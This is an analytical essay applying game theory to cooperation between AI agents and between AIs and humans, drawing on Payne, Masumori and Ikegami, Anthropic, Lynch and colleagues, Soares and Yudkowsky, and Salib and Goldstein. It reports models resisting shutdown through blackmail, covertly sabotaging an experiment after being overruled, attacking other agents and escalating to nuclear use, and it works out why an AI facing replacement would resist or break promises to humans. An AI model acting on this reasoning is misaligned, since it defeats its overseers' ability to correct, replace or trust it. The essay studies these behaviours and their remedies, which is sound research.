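Suppose two self-interested players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly three times, with the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They can reason back from the last round, a method called backward induction.

Nothing follows round 3, so both defect there and get 1 point each, whatever happened before. In round 2, both therefore expect 1 more point whatever they do now. Adding that point to every payoff gives 6, 4, 2 and 1, and defecting still beats cooperating by the same margin. So both defect in round 2 as well, which means that in round 1 both expect 2 more points whatever they do. The payoffs become 7, 5, 3 and 2, and both defect there too. Each ends up with 3 points instead of the 9 they would get if both cooperated in every round.

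This argument assumes that each player is certain that the other is self-interested, certain that the other is certain of this too, and so on. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson relaxed this assumption by supposing that one player sees a small chance, p, that the other simply plays tit for tat.

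A rough calculation shows why a small chance can be enough. Assume pessimistically that every other kind of partner always defects. In a game of N rounds, a player could cooperate until its partner defects, and defect in the last round in any case. Compared with always defecting, this plan loses 1 point against a defector. Against tit for tat it gains 2 points in every round but one, or 2(N − 1) in total. The plan is worthwhile if

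2(N − 1)p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/(2N − 1).

In a game of three rounds, p must be at least 20%. In a game of 100 rounds, half a percent is enough.

A self-interested partner can work this out too. It gains if the first player believes it is playing tit for tat, so it acts that way for as long as doing so benefits it. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on p and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. In a long game, two selfish players therefore cooperate until near the end. Gemini 3 Pro's switch to defection in the final round of Affonso's games looks much like this.

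The simplest remedy is to leave the end uncertain. Another is to make later dealings depend on how this one finishes, as when a supplier needs a good reference from its last customer.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how a deadline affects a violent conflict. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores, which ran from −95 to 1,000, with the first battlefield use of a nuclear weapon at 450. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game at once.

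Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if a game reached its deadline, the side with more territory won. The wins in the table exclude games a model played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
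| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. In one game, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. In another, it held back for 18 turns, then ordered a series of nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20. Gemini had dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs. Its long restraint made the late attack more effective, although Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned this.

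Only one of the three models changed much, and the games with deadlines used different stories from those without. In two of the four stories with deadlines, the player also faced the threat of destruction. In the other two, a race for minerals and a military standoff without that threat, GPT-5.2's highest actions ranged from 450 to 950, compared with 125 to 450 in games without a deadline. So the deadline probably had some effect of its own, but this comparison rests on a handful of games. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in early rounds of one of the stories with a threat of destruction, where nobody enforced the deadline, but gives no figures for those rounds.

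A deadline in these games also gives a losing player a reason to gamble, which the last round of a prisoner's dilemma doesn't. The winner takes everything, so a player that is behind near the end has nothing to lose. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) kept the last round fixed and varied only who was ahead. Nine models advised a country that could launch nuclear weapons at an opponent that couldn't retaliate. The table shows how often three of them recommended a launch, in 30 runs per case with English prompts.

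| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Being in the last round changed Claude Opus 4.6's behavior only when the model was losing. But Touchent wrote in the prompt that the models' leaders expected them to win, and left out any mention of casualties. Changes in wording had effects as large as changes in the situation. In Japanese, Opus launched in 43% of losing positions instead of 90%. Sonnet's launch rate in winning positions rose from 40% to 93% when Touchent told it to write out its analysis in English. With the same prompt but an analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

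### One decisive move

The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the victim could still retaliate afterward. When a single move can settle a conflict, two sides that want peace may attack because each fears that the other will. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed this "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a homeowner and a burglar, both armed, meet in the dark. Both would be happy if the burglar just left, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

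The next table gives one side's payoffs in a game of this kind. The other side's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 100 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 90 | 40 |

A side that strikes while the other waits gets 90 points instead of 100, so neither side wants to attack a partner it trusts to wait. But if the other side is going to strike, striking too brings 40 points instead of 0. If the other side strikes with probability s, waiting is at least as good as striking when 100(1 − s) ≥ 90(1 − s) + 40s, that is, when s is at most 20%.

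A few aggressive agents can lead all the others to attack out of fear. Suppose 10% of agents always attack, 15% are nervous and attack if they see a 10% or greater risk of being attacked, and the rest have the payoffs in the table, so they attack if the risk is above 20%. The aggressive agents give the nervous ones a reason to attack, which raises the risk to 25%. The rest then attack too, although 90% of all agents would have preferred peace.

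Promises do little to stop this. A side that plans to strike gets 90 points if the other waits and only 40 if it doesn't, so it would make the same promise as a peaceful side. Making the first strike less decisive helps more. If an agent could absorb a strike and keep 50 points, perhaps because it had backups that its rival couldn't reach, waiting would be better whatever the other side did.

Payne tried to create this fear in one scenario by telling both sides that the other was preparing a nuclear attack and that whichever struck first would probably survive. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4, the only time in the tournament that a model deliberately did so. Claude opened by pulling its forces back to their starting positions. It reasoned that the intelligence it had received was incomplete, and that acting on it might start the nuclear exchange it was trying to avoid.

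However, the briefing also said that failing to attack first meant certain destruction. A model that believed this did not need to guess what the other side feared, because attacking was best in any case. The scenario is therefore a better test of how far models trust an alarming briefing than of whether they would reason themselves into Schelling's trap.

### Shifting power

One side may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain why the two sides may fail to reach a deal even when both know all the facts.

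Suppose two sides divide an income of 1 in every period, and a point in the next period is worth δ times a point now. A war would give the winner the whole income forever and cost each side c. The declining side would win a war today with probability p, but from the next period on only with a lower probability p′. To keep the peace today, the rising side can offer at most the whole of this period's income. Once it is stronger, it has no reason to leave the declining side more than a war would then bring. The declining side therefore fights now if

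p/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[p′/(1 − δ) − c].

If δ = 0.9, c = 1, p = 0.6 and p′ = 0.5, fighting now is worth 6 − 1 = 5 points to the declining side, and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. So it fights, although the war destroys 2 of the 10 points the two sides could have shared. Both would do better with a lasting split of 5.5 points for the declining side and 4.5 for the rising side, since war is worth only 5 and 3 to them. But the rising side can't commit to this split, and the declining side knows that its rival will demand more as soon as it can.

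Patience supports reciprocity, but here it makes fighting more likely, because a patient side gives more weight to the future, when it will be weaker. In this example, the declining side fights at δ = 0.8 only if its chances will fall below 45%. At δ = 0.9, it fights if they will fall below about 54%.

The problem disappears if something makes the promise binding, such as an outside enforcer or a permanent transfer of resources that keeps the declining side strong. Slower change also helps, because the rising side can then compensate the declining side for each small shift as it happens. Relations between people and increasingly capable AI systems are one case of this problem, and Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have modeled a conflict of that kind.

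In Payne's crises, some briefings described one side as a rising challenger and the other as a declining power. The models reasoned about windows of opportunity in every one of these games. Playing the declining side, Claude wrote that accepting its rival's gains would "trigger cascade effects globally". The briefing had warned of "a cascade of challenges globally", so Claude may simply have been playing the role it was given. Military strength changed only through combat losses, so the rising side's forces didn't grow during the game, and none of the models faced the choice that Fearon and Powell describe. In these scenarios, GPT-5.2 never went beyond a single limited nuclear strike and lost all three of its games.

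### Opposed goals and scarcity

Deadlines, surprise attacks and shifting power can all prevent two sides from achieving a gain available to both. In a zero-sum conflict, no such gain exists. Whatever one side wins the other loses, so mutual cooperation can't give both sides more than mutual defection, and reciprocity and forgiveness can't make both better off.

Payne's crises were close to this, because the two sides competed for a fixed amount of territory. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming". But a concession in this game gave up territory and brought little in return except lighter losses in combat, so the result doesn't show how the models would respond to a compromise that benefited both sides.

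Scarcity can put agents in conflict even when they have no other reason to fight. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two language-model agents next to each other in a simulated world without food. Each started with 20 units of energy, used at least 1 unit per step and died when it ran out. The prompt gave the agents no goal but listed what they could do: move, stay, send messages, share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. If both stay still, each lasts about 20 steps. If one immediately kills the other, the survivor lasts about 40. The total is about 40 steps either way, so sharing energy can lengthen one agent's life only by shortening the other's.

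GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half. The other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o's drop is a difference of only four trials, from five attacks to one.

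GPT-4o attacked less when told it was playing a game, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign that its aggression reflects a survival instinct. A simpler conclusion is that scarcity alone doesn't explain the attacks, because the added sentence didn't change the energy supply. The experiment also combines scarcity with Schelling's problem, since each agent was within reach of another that could kill it first. One agent cited an earlier attack by its neighbor as a reason for striking.

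Agents' behavior in larger societies also depends on the model. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days. Agents died if their energy ran out, and the rules prohibited theft, violence and arson. The crime counts in the table come from *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026).

| Model behind all ten agents | Survivors | Crimes |
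|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |

Hunger doesn't explain this pattern. The Gemini agents committed by far the most crimes even though all of them survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents died out with almost no stealing or fighting. In a fifth town with mixed models, three agents survived. Yetman reports that Claude agents committed crimes there, so their neighbors seem to have influenced their behavior. But Akkil and colleagues varied only the models, so the experiment can't show how more or less energy would have changed the results.

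A larger supply can relieve scarcity, and so can differences in what agents want. Suppose two agents each hold 5 units of energy and 5 of storage space. One values energy at 2 points a unit and storage at 1, and the other has the opposite preferences. Each agent's holding is worth 15 points to it. If they trade so that each has all of the resource it prefers, each holding is worth 20. Rivals for a prize that they can't divide may also gain by avoiding a fight. If the prize is worth 10 points, each side is equally likely to win, and fighting takes 2 points from each, then a fight is worth 3 points on average to each side. A coin toss is worth 5, provided the loser accepts the result.

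### Partners who can't be recognized or observed

Retaliation requires an agent to notice a defection and to find the defector again. Suppose a defection comes to light with probability d, and both players then defect for the rest of the game. With the conventional payoffs, defecting once gains 2 points now. If the partner finds out, it costs 2 points in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

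d ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

Cooperation can survive poor monitoring in long relationships. When δ is 0.9, only one defection in nine needs to be detected, compared with two in three when δ is 0.6.

A defector that can return under a new name never faces the penalty, however long the game lasts. One remedy is to charge a fee for each new name. An agent that defects then gains 2 points now but has to pay the fee before the next round. At δ = 0.9, a fee of 2.3 points is enough to deter it. An honest agent pays the fee only once, out of the 30 points it can expect from steady cooperation, but too high a fee would keep honest newcomers away.

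In CoopEval, the closest experimental comparison, models gained much less from cooperation when their partners changed every round than when they kept the same partner, probably in part because they had trouble interpreting one another's records.

An agent may also see what its partner did without knowing whether the partner meant it. In 86% of Payne's games, at least one random accident made an action more aggressive than the model had intended, and only the side that had the accident knew. That side could have admitted the accident in a public statement, but all three models sometimes considered how to exploit the confusion, for example by letting the other side believe that they were reckless. They had little reason to be honest in a zero-sum game, whereas partners with something to gain from each other would have more reason to explain an accident.

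An authority that watches everyone can solve both problems. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) studies rule enforcement in a simulated society where one party runs all the agents and the enforcement software. It notes that many real tasks involve agents from several organizations, such as a buyer and a seller, and that no single party controls all of them or has everyone's trust.

### A threat to the agent's existence

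An agent that expects to be shut down soon has little future cooperation to lose by defecting. If its discount factor δ is 0.9 and it then learns of a 60% chance of shutdown after each round, its effective δ drops to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, below the 0.5 that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation with the conventional payoffs.

Defection may also remove the threat itself. Suppose an agent can achieve 30 points' worth of its goal if it stays in service and nothing if its owners replace it. Then any chance of preventing the replacement is worth taking, because the agent loses nothing if it fails. This applies even if the agent doesn't value its own survival. It has the same reason to resist if a shutdown would stop it from pursuing any of its goals, or if its owners plan to change those goals.

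The remedy is to leave the agent something to lose. For example, an agent might be sure of 15 points if it stepped aside, because its successor would continue part of its work, and get nothing if it resisted and failed. It would then resist only if its chance of success were above one half.

Only some current models behave as if they wanted to survive. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure, in some runs by a safe route and in others across a zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, even when the route was deadly.

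*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of a threat by adding two sentences to otherwise identical scenarios, one describing a danger to the state's survival and the other raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then recommended nuclear threats or strikes more often. But the two sentences always appeared together, so the mention of a nuclear strike alone might explain the change. The answers were also unstable, because when the researchers asked each question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts.

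In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed models from several developers in fictional scenarios where they could act on their own, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, but no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test. Anthropic had changed how it trained the models without making the scenario less threatening, so a threat of shutdown doesn't lead every capable model to defect.

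Role play probably accounts for part of the original behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer version of the same work, suggests that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it by acting as fictional AI systems usually do. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. These scenarios also tend to combine the threat with a strong goal and a convenient but unethical way to achieve it, so the threat is not the only influence on the model's behavior.

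In the training experiments, a model misbehaved much less when it was taught the reasons for good behavior than when it saw only examples of it. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI passed up an opportunity to misbehave, and its rate of misbehavior across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

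A model that gets a perfect score on a familiar test can still misbehave in new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those it had trained on. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new situations. In one, a research team's AI agent had objected to a planned experiment because the experiment would remove a model's ability to say that it withdrew its consent. The project leader overruled the objection.

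Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of these it hid what it had done. Many of the other eleven models blocked or altered the experiment openly, but only Kimi K2.6 did so secretly, in a single run. The threat was to something the agent appeared to value, not to its own existence. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates can't be used to rank the models. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

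### What greater capability changes

Greater capability is most likely to help with scarcity and poor observation. Capable agents can find new resources, get more out of the ones they have and notice trades that others miss. They can also keep better records and detect more defections. But an agent that wants as much steel as possible will be short of it however much there is. The skills that expose defections also help to hide them, so observation improves only if the agents checking for defection gain more than those trying to conceal it.

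A known last round threatens cooperation more when agents are capable, because they are more likely to reason back from it and defect from the start. In the remedy that Kreps and colleagues describe, players cooperate because each suspects the other may be a tit for tat player. Capable agents may understand each other too well for this to work. If two copies of one model know that both are purely self-interested, neither can have that suspicion, and they would need another reason to cooperate, such as their similarity.

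Rapid progress also makes shifts in power larger and more sudden. One upgrade might change the balance as much as years of gradual growth, leaving no time to compensate for each small step. An agent that forecasts well will see its decline coming while it can still act. Similarly, an agent that learns early of a plan to replace it has more time to resist, and greater capability gives it more ways to do so.

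Surprise attacks become more tempting if attack improves faster than defense. In the game above, suppose better weapons raise the payoff from 90 to 98 for striking a side that waits. Waiting is then the better choice only if the risk of attack is below about 5%, down from 20%. Better backups and defenses would have the opposite effect.

The experiments offer little evidence about the effect of capability itself. Masumori and Ikegami associate aggression with larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Claude models blackmailed less as they grew more capable, but Anthropic attributes the decline to changes in training.

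The ability to make unbreakable promises that others can check would help with most of these conditions. A rising side could then guarantee the division of 5.5 to 4.5, and two frightened sides could both commit to waiting. Readable code might make such promises possible, but a rising agent would also have to show that its later versions will run the same code.

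## Whether cooperation extends to weaker agents, including humans

AI agents that could make binding promises to one another might live in peace among themselves and still treat humans badly. The economist Scott Sumner expects agents to become more ethical as they become more intelligent. In a response, *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, the blogger Peter McCluskey divides this hope into two claims. The first is that cooperative agents, with ethics at least as advanced as ours, will dominate the world. The second is that those agents will cooperate with humans. McCluskey gives the first claim a probability of more than 90% but finds the second much less certain.

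Most evidence that capable agents settle into cooperation has little bearing on whether they would cooperate with weaker agents, because it comes from agents of similar ability that had something to gain from each other. In an enlarged version of Axelrod's tournament, the best strategies cooperated strongly with one another and exploited weaker ones. Similarly, an animal's cells cooperate so closely that they form a single organism, which may live by eating other organisms.

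Sumner is also optimistic because people's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests they take into account, has widened. McCluskey points out that we judge this trend by our current standards, so a passing fashion would look like progress too. Parents have increasingly restricted their children's freedom to roam, like zookeepers who put safety ahead of happiness, and McCluskey can imagine AI treating people that way. Our treatment of cats and chickens may be a useful comparison. To McCluskey, greater intelligence doesn't seem to have improved it, while greater wealth seems to have improved it slightly. Most people seem to know the ethical objections to factory farming but respond mainly to cost. One commenter objects that we can't learn anything from human morality about AI systems based on language models, which would undermine Sumner's optimism as much as the comparison with chickens.

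### What unequal power does to reciprocity

A threat to stop cooperating deters an agent only if it would be worse off without the cooperation. Suppose a strong agent and a weak one play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the conventional payoffs, except that the strong agent does well even without its partner, so its payoff for mutual defection is closer to the 3 points it gets for mutual cooperation. The table shows what deters the strong agent from defecting, using the formulas for grim trigger and for the limit on forgiveness in an endless game without errors.

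| Strong agent's payoff for mutual defection | Lowest δ at which grim trigger deters it | Highest q that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

As the strong agent needs its partner less, the partner must forgive less to keep it cooperating. Once the strong agent gets 3 points from mutual defection, the same as from mutual cooperation, the partner can't deter it from defecting by threatening to stop cooperating.

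Hilbe and colleagues describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment in which one randomly chosen participant could replace a co-player with an inactive player every ten rounds. A replaced player earned nothing while inactive. Participants with this power kept their co-players cooperating while cooperating substantially less themselves. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that great power leads to rivalry instead of responsibility. Since the power was assigned at random, the powerful participants' behavior probably came from their position rather than their character.

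People may also exploit others through a representative. In an experiment modeled on climate negotiations, participants who did not extort others themselves still voted for representatives who did. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that this let them profit from extortion without feeling guilty. An owner who has an AI agent bargain for them is in a similar position.

However, an agent can be stronger than each of the others without being stronger than all of them together. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI would face reprisals from many other people if it killed one chief executive to avoid a shutdown. Millidge's condition of roughly equal power depends on the same idea.

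But a coalition has to form and stay together. Suppose one agent has strength 5 and nine others have strength 1 each. The nine can defeat it if they all fight, but each would rather leave the fighting to the rest. The strong agent can also offer some of them a share of what it seizes. If three change sides, its side is stronger by 8 to 6.

Even a successful coalition of AI agents might not protect humans. Its members could restrain the strongest AI for their own safety and still agree to take what humans own. They would have a selfish reason to protect the weak if each expected newer systems to overtake it, because it might then need the same protection. They would lose this reason if they could protect themselves with agreements that leave humans out.

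### Promises to humans

Some people hope that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would cooperate with humans even if humans couldn't retaliate. They point to decision theories under which agents cooperate in a single round. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue against this hope in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

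An agent that follows such a theory cooperates only if the other party's choice depends on the agent's, because otherwise cooperating gains it nothing. PrudentBot, for example, defects against a program that always cooperates.

Suppose an AI that humans could still shut down promises to share its resources with them if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Keeping that promise helps the AI only if humans would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. Humans could base their decision on this only by examining the AI beforehand and working out how the superintelligence would think, which nobody can do. The superintelligence could therefore conclude that humans would have released it even if it was going to break the promise.

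Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence might keep its agreements with other superintelligences, which can inspect its reasoning, but break its agreements with humans. Other AIs could still trust it after it broke a promise to humans. Soares and Yudkowsky compare the human position to that of someone buying a used car for $8,000. If the car is worth $10,000 to the buyer when it works and nothing when it doesn't, it is worth buying only if it has at least an 80% chance of working. But dealers who can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out the broken ones, even if they are honest with mechanics.

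An AI might also keep its word because it values doing so, but Soares and Yudkowsky consider this unlikely. In their account, people have a general distaste for cheating because natural selection couldn't easily produce genes for keeping promises only when reputation was at stake. They doubt that AI training would produce the same general distaste. Even people often broke their word when power was very unequal. European colonists, for example, broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, although some European groups mostly kept theirs.

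Soares and Yudkowsky accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honorable people. They don't expect this to last, and note that few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. But nobody has been able to test whether a trained habit of honesty would survive such a large increase in ability.

Critics reply that the argument works better against large requests than small ones. A superintelligence might control so much that sparing humanity would take less than a millionth of its resources. A slight reason would then be enough, such as a weak preference left over from training or a small chance of a reward. Suppose sparing humans takes a billionth of its resources, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will later meet a civilization willing to give it resources equal to a thousandth of its own in return. The expected reward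 then equals the resources used to spare humans.

Defenders of the argument answer that sparing humans would still take some resources, even if only a few, and that the AI could use them for many other things with some chance of a reward. Even if the critics are right, an AI that would willingly leave humans a planet might still kill many of them while taking control or racing against another AI.

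### How trade could replace trust

The promise that Soares and Yudkowsky describe has to be kept after the AI has become the stronger side. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, instead propose many small exchanges in which each side benefits while the other can still hurt it.

Their model concerns AIs that think strategically, have goals that conflict with ours and are moderately powerful, meaning they might defeat humans but would take a risk by trying. Under current law, such an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a new system's would overlap by 80%, the company gains by replacing it. The company keeps the benefits, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back. The AI can't achieve its goals if its owner shuts it down or reprograms it.

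Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. For humans, "attack" covers shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For AIs, it means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their own goals. The table gives the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans leave AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
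| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so attacking is each side's best move whatever the other does. The order of the payoffs rests on the assumptions that conflict destroys wealth and that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, but they choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

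In Salib and Goldstein's model, giving an AI a right not to be shut down or reprogrammed is not enough to make humans and the AI leave each other alone. Humans who respect this right can still make the AI work for them, though they must treat it better than before. The AI then gets 1,500 points for obeying, which it prefers to the 1,000 it would get from fighting. Humans get 3,500, which they prefer to the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AI alone. If humans did leave it alone, the AI would get 5,000 points by attacking them and only 3,000 by not attacking.

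The arrangement also depends on the exact payoffs. The AI must get more than 1,000 points and humans must keep more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If attacking a side that doesn't fight back brings only 3,999 points instead of 5,000, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no division meets both conditions. Humans would also always have a reason to withdraw the right, because every point it gives the AI comes from them, and an AI that expects them to withdraw it will attack first.

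Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs rights that create new wealth, similar to those corporations already have. An AI with the right to make contracts could trade a vaccine design for computing time and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue people who damaged it, since otherwise they could dictate terms by threatening to damage it.

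In the model, each exchange gives each side 3 points, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could get from a successful attack. A single contract not to attack wouldn't remove the incentive to attack, because a successful attacker would leave no court able to enforce it.

### How much trade it takes

This result depends on the assumption that an attacker loses what it earned in earlier rounds. In Salib and Goldstein's worked example, cooperation earns each side 4 points a round for three rounds. Attacking a peaceful opponent in any round leaves the attacker with a total of 10 points, so cooperating throughout earns more, 12 points. But if the attacker could keep its earlier earnings, attacking in the third round would bring 8 + 10 = 18 points.

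Only future trade can deter an attacker that keeps its past earnings. With the larger payoffs, each side must always expect at least 1,667 more exchanges, which requires a δ of about 0.9994. At a δ of 0.999, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000 points, so no number of exchanges would deter an attack, although Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting the future would generally just raise the number needed.

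In a busy economy, 1,667 exchanges might take very little time, so it makes more sense to compare the yearly gains from trade with what an agent could seize by attacking. If the agent values next year's income at 95% of this year's, the yearly gains would have to be at least one-twentieth of what it could seize for trade to be worth as much as an attack.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than an attack. The next table shows how high the risk of being attacked must be before attacking becomes the better choice for either side.

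| Value of lasting trade to each side | Highest tolerable risk of attack |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 5,500 | 33% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Trade that is worth only slightly more than an attack therefore barely protects against the fear of a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein think the law can reduce that fear by showing that humans intend to trade. They favor granting the rights while AIs are still weak, because humans would then be giving up a chance to exploit them, which makes the intention to trade more believable.

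In this scheme, forgiveness applies only to small offenses, because the loser of a successful attack is in no position to forgive. If an AI or a human breaks a contract, a court can make the offender pay, and the two can then trade again.

### Whether trade would last

Trade can prevent conflict between AIs and humans only while humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to become better than humans at every task they value, but argue that trade could continue because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty is an accountant who charges $300 to prepare Alice's tax return. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, twice as fast as Betty, but she hires Betty because she would otherwise give up $500 of legal work.

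An AI might hire people for the same reason. If its goal were to find as many prime numbers as possible and its supply of computer chips were limited, it would do better to pay humans to maintain its servers than to use computing power to control repair robots. Humans don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that if energy were the scarce resource, the AI would have a strong incentive to take all of it and let humans starve.

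Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. An AI choosing between trade and conquest would compare the value of human work with the value of using humans' land, energy and other property itself. In a forum discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a commenter asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply on the article's behalf was that much depends on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. Such an advantage would give humans an income, but it wouldn't stop their share of the world's property from shrinking.

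A shrinking share could also weaken humans' bargaining position. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of resources from war, so both would do better with a deal that divides the 20% war would destroy. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, it can expect 76% from war and humans can expect 4%. A deal is still possible, but it could leave humans with anything from 4% to 24%. If the AI is certain to win and war destroys nothing, avoiding war saves no resources for the two sides to share.

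Trade also needs courts that can enforce judgments against the stronger party. Courts can do this today because governments are more powerful than nearly everyone who appears before them. If AIs came to run most of the economy and its security, courts would depend on the cooperation of the parties they were meant to restrain. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could keep some power to retaliate, for instance through a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI more than it would hurt people.

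Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But trade protects people only if those with power value it. Portugal's Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants, which damaged the country's commerce and made foreign merchants reluctant to do business there. They use this case to show why the weaker party needs legal protection, but it also shows that a powerful institution may destroy profitable trade for its own gain.

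Finally, an AI must want things it can get by trading. The AI that looks for primes is an easy case because it can always use more computing power. An AI that wanted to decide how people live would want something that many people wouldn't sell. An AI that cared only about finishing one task by Friday would have little interest in decades of future trade.

### Rights that make AI more dangerous

The rights themselves might help an AI outgrow its need for humans. Salib and Goldstein say this would increase the danger if three things were true:

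1. The AI is moderately powerful when it receives its rights.
2. It can use those rights to become substantially more powerful.
3. It becomes so powerful that it has nothing to fear from attacking humans and nothing to gain from trading with them.

They expect the benefits to outweigh this risk because, in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway. But some critics think these three conditions would probably hold. If so, rights would only delay the conflict until humans had no chance of winning it. The comparison depends heavily on how likely AIs without rights would be to attack. If many wouldn't, giving them the means to grow stronger is harder to justify.

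Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. For example, the law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and require them to disclose how they use their computing power. They also advise against giving AIs comprehensive privacy rights or a right to copy themselves. An AI that earns money has something to lose, so fines and trading bans could deter it. But these duties would help only if humans could detect violations, and an AI that would soon no longer need to trade with humans would have little to fear from a trading ban.

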